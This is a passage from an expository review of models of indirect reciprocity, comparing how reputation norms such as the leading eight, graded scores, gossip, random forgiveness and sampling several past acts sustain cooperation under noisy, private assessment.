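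L1 and L7 gain so much because graded scores remove an advantage that unconditional helpers had over them. With two labels, L1 followers often refuse to help someone they have misjudged, and others then think badly of the followers who refused. In the mixed population, L1 followers thought well of 97% of unconditional helpers but only 88% of other L1 followers. A single unconditional helper had a 9.7% chance of taking over a population of L1 followers, compared with 2% for a newcomer who does as well as the rest. Defectors then replaced the helpers. With eleven levels, L1 followers think well of both groups, and the helper's chance of taking over falls to 2%.

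Unconditional helpers can still take over by luck, and defectors then replace them two times in three. After that, everything depends on p, the chance that a single follower of the norm can take over a population of defectors. Balancing the takeovers in each direction gives the norm a share of time of about

1/(1.03 + 0.019/p).

For L1, p rises from 4.3% with two labels to 11.7% with eleven levels, and the formula gives a share of 84%. For L3 to L5, p is only 0.4% or 0.5%, so defectors prevail most of the time.

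When Schmid and colleagues doubled the noise to 10%, cooperation stayed near 85% under L1, L2 and L7. Their figures for L8 at that noise level conflict. They report cooperation well above 75% for all four successful norms in the introduction, but at least 60% for L8 in the results section and above 50% in a figure caption. The 75% figure cannot be right for L8, because even at 5% noise the population spends only 71% of the time in L8 or unconditional help, and a population of defectors doesn't cooperate at all. The safest reading is that cooperation under L8 stays above 50%.

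### Why four norms still fail

Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, but not the other four leading-eight norms, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help another bad person. Schmid and colleagues call such norms gullible. They conclude that, for a norm to succeed when information is private and noisy, observers must disapprove when a bad person refuses to help another bad person. They add this requirement to the four properties that define the leading eight.

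A longer scale cannot correct this. Suppose Ana follows one of the gullible norms in a population of defectors and thinks a share g of them are good. When a defector refuses to help someone, Ana lowers his score if she thinks the recipient is good and raises it if she thinks the recipient is bad. Ignoring errors, she therefore approves of a share 1 − g of all refusals. If g is below one half, scores drift upward and more defectors become good in her eyes. If g is much above one half, scores drift downward. So g settles near one half whether the scale has two levels or eleven. Helping about half the defectors lowers Ana's payoff, and she gets nothing back.

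The gullible norms looked much better in the mixed population because two thirds of the players were not defectors. Most refusals hurt good people, so defectors' scores fell. With 5% noise, the same calculation predicts that L3 followers will think well of 4.1% of defectors in that population, which matches Schmid's simulation. A norm can therefore identify defectors well while they are a minority and still be unable to displace them once they are the majority.

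Peña and colleagues also favor L2, one of the norms that meet the new requirement, but for a different reason. Of the two leading-eight norms that did well across their games, only L2 remains stable in all of them when players always carry out their intended acts and assessment errors are very rare. Under L2, a bad donor is supposed to make amends by helping everyone, including other bad people, and observers disapprove if he refuses. L1, L7 and L8 also meet the requirement but fail in some of those games, so disapproving of such refusals is not enough in general.

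The stricter verdict also has a drawback. Under L7 and L8, a bad donor can become good only by helping a good recipient. If everyone starts with a bad score, there is no good recipient to help, and even a misread act doesn't earn a good score. Schmid and colleagues confirmed that followers of L7 and L8 then think badly of everyone indefinitely. L1 and L2 avoid this because bad people who follow them help one another and earn good scores for it. They are the only two of the four successful norms that can rebuild cooperation after a complete loss of trust.

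### Why more levels are not always better

When Schmid and colleagues went from two labels to three levels, L2's share of time fell from 89% to 46%, and it recovered only on longer scales. They attribute the drop to a buffer that protects defectors as well as people who were misjudged, so players waste more help on defectors. L2 is especially exposed to this, they argue, because it was already common with two labels and had less to gain.

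The takeover chances suggest that unconditional helpers also contribute to the fall. With two labels, they had only a 0.2% chance of taking over a population of L2 followers, far below the neutral 2%. L2 followers refused one another so often that someone who always helped gave up considerably more of her own payoff, and observers also blamed her for helping people they thought were bad. When scores correct most misjudgments, L2 followers help almost everyone, and this difference disappears. If unconditional helpers were already neutral at three levels, as they are at eleven, a share of 46% would imply a p of about 1.7%, the same as L2 had with two labels. The fall could then come entirely from L2 losing a protection against unconditional helpers that depended on frequent mistakes.

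For all four successful norms, cooperation was highest at an intermediate number of levels, below the eleven of the main simulations. The six refusals that a top-rated player can get away with can hardly explain the lower cooperation at eleven levels, because players have about 100,000 turns as donor before anyone compares payoffs, and unconditional defectors lose their good scores near the beginning.

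Lasting mistakes are a more plausible cause, and the rules allow them. Suppose Ana follows L1 among 49 defectors and thinks that 48 of them are bad and one is good. Whenever that one refuses another defector, she regards his refusal as justified and raises his score. She lowers it only when he refuses her, which is about once in 49 turns. With two labels, one such refusal is enough for her to see him as bad. With eleven levels and a score of +5, he would need six more losses than gains, which practically never happens. Some defectors can reach such a high score because everyone starts at 0. Those who act first refuse people who are still good, so their scores fall, but those who act later often refuse people whose scores have already fallen, so their own scores rise. This mistake continually lowers the payoffs of the norm followers who make it, which makes it harder for them to take over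 a population of defectors.

The best number of levels probably depends on the norm, the noise and the competing strategies. Schmid and colleagues compare their result with research on survey scales, which finds little benefit beyond about ten categories. Yamamoto and colleagues think experiments have not settled the right number for reputations. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* (2023) suggests that the result could help in designing artificial reputation systems. But the result applies more directly to impressions that people form for themselves, because a website that shows everyone the same score already removes the private disagreements whose effects graded scores reduce.

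### The players nobody tested

The simulations could not show whether players with a high score would use it to get away with helping less, as the most successful students in Zurich did, because the only competing strategies were to always help or never help. Schmid argues that the graded leading eight, unlike graded image scoring, do not give players an incentive to do just enough to stay above the threshold. Observers take the recipient's reputation into account when they judge a player, and she doesn't know what each observer thinks of each recipient, so she cannot calculate the minimum she has to do to stay above it.

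But once a norm is established and nearly everyone is good, that calculation is easy. Helping almost always raises a donor's score by one, and refusing almost always lowers it by one, whoever the recipient is. Suppose Ana is the only deviant among L1 followers who use eleven levels, and she refuses a random 29% of the people she meets. With 5% noise, observers approve of her 69% of the time. Her score therefore tends to rise, and balancing upward against downward steps, as in Ben's case, shows that fewer than 1% of observers think she is bad. She receives almost as much help as everyone else but gives less, so she nets about 4.25 from one turn as donor and one as recipient, compared with 4 for the others.

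That advantage of about 6% depends heavily on the number of levels. With five levels, Ana does best by refusing about 15% of people, gaining roughly 0.1. With three, she does best by refusing about 5% and gains only 0.01. With two labels and everyone else in good standing, she loses by refusing anyone who deserves help. Three levels already reduce misjudgments from 5% to 0.26%, so at this noise level, adding more gives little extra protection but makes refusing help considerably more profitable. The graded norms can therefore keep out unconditional defectors without being evolutionarily stable.

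Small changes to the norm may also cause problems. With two labels, Hilbe and colleagues found that L2 could resist both unconditional strategies but still lose to a variant that differed in one judgment. For b between about 1.5 and 5, the winning variant disapproved when a good donor refused to help a bad recipient. Schmid and colleagues did not test such variants with scores, and Schmid cautions that the results may not hold for a wider range of competing strategies or for populations where new strategies appear often.

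Everyone in these simulations also used the same scale and threshold. Different scales could create disagreement even if nobody misread anything. If Ana used eleven levels and Dev used three, two refusals by a top-rated player would make Dev rate him as bad, while Ana would still rate him +3. Dev would then refuse to help him, and Ana would disapprove of Dev.

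## When do extra reputation values make no difference?

In the simulations where graded scores worked so well, each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing any given act, so people based their opinions of one another largely on the same evidence. In their work on opinion synchronization, Murase and Hilbe studied the opposite extreme, where only one randomly chosen observer sees each act. They proved that in this case no norm that makes help depend on reputation can be evolutionarily stable, however many reputation values it uses.

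### Why separate evidence removes the incentive

Suppose Ana is the donor, Ben is the recipient and Dev is the only observer. Dev judges Ana using his own opinion of Ben, which comes from an act that Ana didn't see, so she can't infer it from her own. If she helps the people she thinks are good and refuses the rest, she looks to Dev like someone who helps at random.

To turn this into a proof for two values, let everyone except Ana follow the same norm and help exactly those they think are good. Let x be the share of encounters in which Ana helps, however she decides. Let A be the chance that an observer thinks well of her after she helps, and A′ the chance after she refuses. Both numbers depend on the norm and on how many people observers think are good, but not on whom Ana chooses to help. The chance that others help her is then

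xA + (1 − x)A′ = A′ + (A − A′)x,

and her net payoff from one turn in each role is

bA′ + [b(A − A′) − c]x.

This is a straight line in x. If b(A − A′) is larger than c, Ana earns the most by helping everyone, and if it is smaller, by helping no one. Discriminating is never the single best choice. If the two are equal, as in generous scoring, every way of behaving earns the same.

The formulas of Murase and Hilbe give these values when observers misjudge 2% of acts and b/c is 5.

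| Assessment rule | Good opinions among followers | A | A′ | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | Help everyone |
| Simple standing | 87.5% | 0.98 | 0.14 | Help everyone |
| Stern judging | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Help no one |
| Shunning | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Help no one |

Under simple standing, a follower nets 3.5 and someone who helps everybody nets 3.9. Under stern judging, helping has no effect on a donor's reputation, because observers are as likely to think the recipient bad as good. Murase and Hilbe also simulated 100 players, one of whom deviated. The results fell on the predicted line whether the deviant helped at random or followed a conditional strategy.

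Simple standing does better when unconditional helpers are no longer rare. The two types can coexist, and earlier studies found that this mixture keeps defectors out. But a player who helps at random 87.5% of the time earns exactly as much as a follower of simple standing, however common such players become, because nobody can tell the two apart. Murase and Hilbe leave open whether a mixture of several norms could resist every deviant.

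The same argument limits a 2026 result by Peña and colleagues. They showed that, under public assessment and without execution errors, a norm is consistent exactly when observers call its followers good more often than anyone who deviates. No norm can meet this condition when opinions are independent, because someone who helps at random with the right probability is called good just as often as a follower.

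### More labels, the same straight line

In the supplement to their paper, Murase and Hilbe extend the proof to M labels. The norm now needs two tables of probabilities, R^C for acts of help and R^D for refusals. Each row stands for the recipient's label in the observer's eyes and each column for a label the donor may receive. If **h** lists the shares of the M labels and **P** lists the chance that a donor helps someone with each label, then

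A − A′ = **h**ᵀ(R^C − R^D)**P**.

This is a single number however large M is, and it multiplies x as before, so the best reply is still to help everyone or no one.

They illustrate this with two three-label norms that sustain stable cooperation under public assessment. Under both, donors help only good people. The entries show the donor's new label.

| Recipient, in the observer's eyes | First norm: helps | First norm: refuses | Second norm: helps | Second norm: refuses |
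|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | bad | good | bad |
| Neutral | good | good | good | good |
| Bad | bad | neutral | neutral | good |

When each act has a single observer and errors are rare, the equations give a share of good opinions of only 38% under the first norm and 62% under the second. Simple standing, which has two labels, does much better. Under both three-label norms, A − A′ is about 0.38, so Ana does best by helping everyone if b is more than about 2.6 times c, and by helping no one otherwise. With b = 5 and c = 1, a follower of the first norm nets 1.5, while someone who helps everyone nets 2.1.

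In these equations a new label replaces the old one, but with a running score the effect of one act depends on the acts before it. The line then bends, as it does with image scoring on a three-step scale, and Ana's best reply may be to help most of the time. Murase and Hilbe nevertheless apply their conclusion to whole-number scores, and the argument about random helpers supports this. If opinions are independent, a follower of any such norm looks like someone who helps at random at the same overall rate, and that person earns just as much. Donors had no strict incentive to discriminate under first-order records for a similar reason, but here the problem also affects norms with justified defection.

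The theorem concerns stability and doesn't imply that cooperation is low. It also doesn't contradict the success of graded scores, since the players who used them mostly saw the same acts and faced only unconditional helpers and defectors.

### How closely opinions have to agree

In cases between one observer per act and fully public reputations, the outcome depends on how well Ana's opinion of Ben predicts Dev's. Murase and Hilbe measure this by h_G, the chance that Dev thinks well of Ben, given that Ana does. Let h_B be the chance that Dev thinks well of Ben, given that Ana thinks badly of him. When opinions are independent, both equal h, the overall share of good opinions. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0.

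Now let D_G be the amount by which helping, compared with refusing, raises a donor's chance of a good reputation with an observer who thinks well of the recipient, and let D_B be the same for an observer who thinks badly of him. For a two-valued norm that ignores the donor's own label, discriminating is the best way to act if

b[h_G D_G + (1 − h_G)D_B] > c

b[h_B D_G + (1 − h_B)D_B] < c.

The first condition makes it worthwhile to help people Ana thinks are good, and the second makes it worthwhile to refuse the others. If opinions are independent, the two brackets are identical, so the conditions can't both hold.

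People who see the same acts can still disagree about them. When everyone sees everything but judges privately, h and h_G are both ½ under stern judging, so Ana's opinion is still no guide to Dev's. Under simple standing, with 2% of judgments wrong, h_G is about 98%, but h_B is only about one half. This is because a bad opinion of Ben has two main sources, which are roughly equally common. Either Ana alone has misjudged him, or he has refused someone whom he alone thought bad, and nearly everyone condemns him. Ana can't tell which has happened, so if she refuses Ben, there is an even chance that Dev will judge her bad. That risk is worth taking only if a good reputation is worth fairly little, and discriminating is stable only for b/c between about 1.06 and 2.08. At b/c = 5, Ana does better to help Ben even though she thinks he is bad.

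The extra levels in graded scores address a different part of this problem by making disagreements rare. But when Ana does wrongly think someone is bad, Dev almost certainly disagrees with her.

### Gossip

People could also keep two labels and talk to one another. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, let everyone form private opinions, each based on a randomly chosen act, and then gossip before the next round of judging. In one version, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion of a third party with that of a random peer. After T such rounds in a population of N, disagreement has shrunk by a factor of e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. In the other version, each person consults one shared source with probability Q, which shrinks disagreement by a factor of 1 − Q². The two versions are therefore equivalent if

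τ = −log(1 − Q²).

Unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators then compete under stern judging. With b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2%, defectors always take over if nobody gossips. With gossip at τ = 0.4, a population of discriminators is stable, and many starting mixtures lead to it. Kawakatsu and colleagues derived an exact formula for the minimum τ needed for stability, which is 0.12 for these values. In a population of 100, that means 12 rounds of copying, or asking the shared source about one person in three. At b/c = 2, the minimum rises to 0.34.

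The minimum makes discriminators stable without making them very cooperative, as their equations show for a population of discriminators.

| Gossip duration τ | Equivalent chance of asking the shared source | Good opinions | Agreement h_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 33% | 56% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The effect here comes entirely from sharing information. Nobody in the model knows more than anyone else, and a person who copies a peer is as likely to pick up a mistake as to correct one. But a mistake that everybody shares does less harm, because people who refuse to help the misjudged person no longer look unjust to anyone. Kawakatsu and colleagues also found that biased gossip, in which people pass on false opinions, can help or hinder cooperation depending on the direction and size of the bias.

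Murase and Hilbe derived the same minimum amount of gossip from their own conditions and showed that, above it, discriminators resist deviants with any action rule, including those who help at random. Two labels are therefore enough for stable cooperation when people gossip enough. But gossiping never reduces a player's payoff in either model, and neither model includes deviants who judge by a different rule.

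### Forgiving at random

A probability can also replace an extra label. Under some norms, a bad donor who helps a good person is forgiven only with probability r. If nearly everyone is good, a bad reputation then lasts 1/r turns as donor on average, so a good one is worth b/r by the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues. With r = ½ and b = 5, it is worth 10, the same as under a norm that adds a neutral label and always makes offenders help twice.

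This works because assessment is public. In effect, the community makes one random decision about whether to forgive someone, and everyone sees the result. If each observer made that decision separately, forgiveness could create disagreements, because Dev might forgive someone whom Ana still thinks is bad.

In their 2021 study of generosity, Schmid and colleagues tested private forgiveness of this kind with the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes gives a good verdict when the norm prescribes a bad one. Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when the norm prescribes refusal. They first simulated 90 players, divided equally among L1 followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, with 5% of observations wrong and 5% generosity.

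| Kind of generosity | L1 followers who think badly of one another | Defectors they think are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| In assessment | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| In action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity made followers think worse of one another, because a follower who has privately forgiven a defector disapproves when other followers refuse to help that defector. Even without misreadings, it led L1 followers to think badly of 4.1% of their fellow followers. Action generosity avoids this because everyone can see the generous act, but it means helping defectors.

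Schmid and colleagues then let strategies evolve under the same conditions as in the graded-score simulations, but with two labels. Defectors made up 65.8% of the population on average when L1 followers showed no generosity, 67.0% with moderate action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Of the eight, only L7 benefited from generosity. Its share rose from 24.3% to 27.4% with action generosity, but defection was still the most common strategy. Consistent standing (L2), already the most common of the eight with two labels, did best without generosity.

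In Schmid and colleagues' model, observers forgive every kind of offense at the same rate, including refusing to help a good person. Murase and Hilbe made only one judgment random. Under their norm, observers approve half the time when a donor helps a bad recipient, which puts it halfway between simple standing and stern judging. When all 100 players see every act and misjudge 2% of them, about 90% of opinions are good, and discriminating is stable over a wide range of b/c. Under these conditions, discriminating is not stable at any b/c with stern judging, or at b/c above about 2 with simple standing.

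If observers approve of helping a bad person only half the time, unconditional helpers get less credit than under simple standing. Many discriminators also avoid the blame they would get under stern judging for helping someone the observer has misjudged. Refusing to help a good person is still judged bad, so defectors gain little. Randomizing the right verdict can therefore fix a two-label norm, but only when opinions are already partly correlated. The stable range narrowed as Murase and Hilbe lowered the chance of seeing each act, and it vanished in the limit of one observer per act.

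### Looking twice

The remaining fix is to give observers more evidence. Michel-Mata and colleagues used the setting in which Murase and Hilbe's theorem rules out stable discrimination, with two labels, no gossip, and observers who sample acts independently. But each of their observers samples M of a person's past acts, judges each by the norm, and calls the person good if enough of them pass. Under the rule "look twice, forgive once", one good act out of two is enough.

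The second look turns the straight line into a curve, as in Berger and Grüne's model. This also makes the rule much better than random forgiveness at distinguishing mistakes from habits. We can compare someone who means to help everyone with someone who never helps, both under image scoring, when 2% of attempts to help fail and 2% of judgments are wrong.

| How an observer decides | Helper looks bad | Defector looks good |
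|---|---|---|
| One act | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Two acts, one good act is enough | 0.15% | 4.0% |
| Two acts, both must be good | 7.7% | 0.04% |
| One act, with 96% of bad verdicts forgiven at random | 0.16% | 96% |

The rule works only if observers both take a second look and are tolerant. Taking a second look without tolerance makes things worse for honest people, and Michel-Mata and colleagues found that such strict observers do worse than single-look observers against unconditional strategies under every norm they tested. Tolerant observers who look only once protect defectors almost as well as they protect helpers.

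With b/c = 5, tolerant discriminators are stable against unconditional helpers and defectors under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning. They think well of one another more than 99.8% of the time. This is a large change for stern judging, under which independent observers who look only once form random opinions. If most people are good, most of Ana's acts look justified, so she no longer loses her good reputation over an occasional disagreement about a recipient.

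The rule also persists when people disagree about the norm. In some runs, part of the population permanently used image scoring and the rest used stern judging. Many starting mixtures still led to populations of discriminators, with cooperation above 97.5%. Actions toward good people are judged the same way under both norms, so most acts are judged good under both.

Like tolerant scoring, remembering a second act has much the same effect as adding a third reputation value. The three-label norms that Murase and Hilbe tested did badly under independent observation. They added a label but no memory, since each new act overwrote the last. At least in this setting, the number of acts an opinion is based on matters more than the number of labels available.

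Looking twice does not help discriminators much when they are rare. Stern judging is one of the gullible norms, so a newcomer who follows it among defectors thinks well of half of them if she looks once, and of about 62% if she looks twice and is tolerant. She helps these defectors and they don't help her in return, so a rare tolerant discriminator can't spread.

Image scoring is also vulnerable to players who help at random. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that players who help with a fixed probability between about 0.8 and 1 can invade a population made up only of tolerant discriminators. They report that a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators resists such players, but they tested probabilities only in steps of 0.1. According to their equations, at b/c = 5 the mixture is about 97% tolerant discriminators, who help in 97.8% of encounters, and 3% strict ones, who help in 89.7%.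 A random helper whose rate lies between these two would earn slightly more than either. The nearest probabilities they tested, 0.9 and 1, give rates of 88.2% and 98.0% after failed attempts, just outside this range. The best random helper gains only about 0.007 on a payoff of 3.9, so such players would spread slowly.

Evolution does not always favor observing more acts, even when doing so carries no payoff penalty. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let players choose sample sizes from two to ten, with the share of good acts required for a good reputation held fixed, populations usually settled on the smallest size available. Observers who sample more acts are more accurate and cooperate more with one another. But they also regard players who sample fewer acts as good, and those players can occasionally refuse to cooperate with them without losing a good reputation. Larger samples spread only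 when errors were frequent or the benefit of cooperation was very high compared with its cost.
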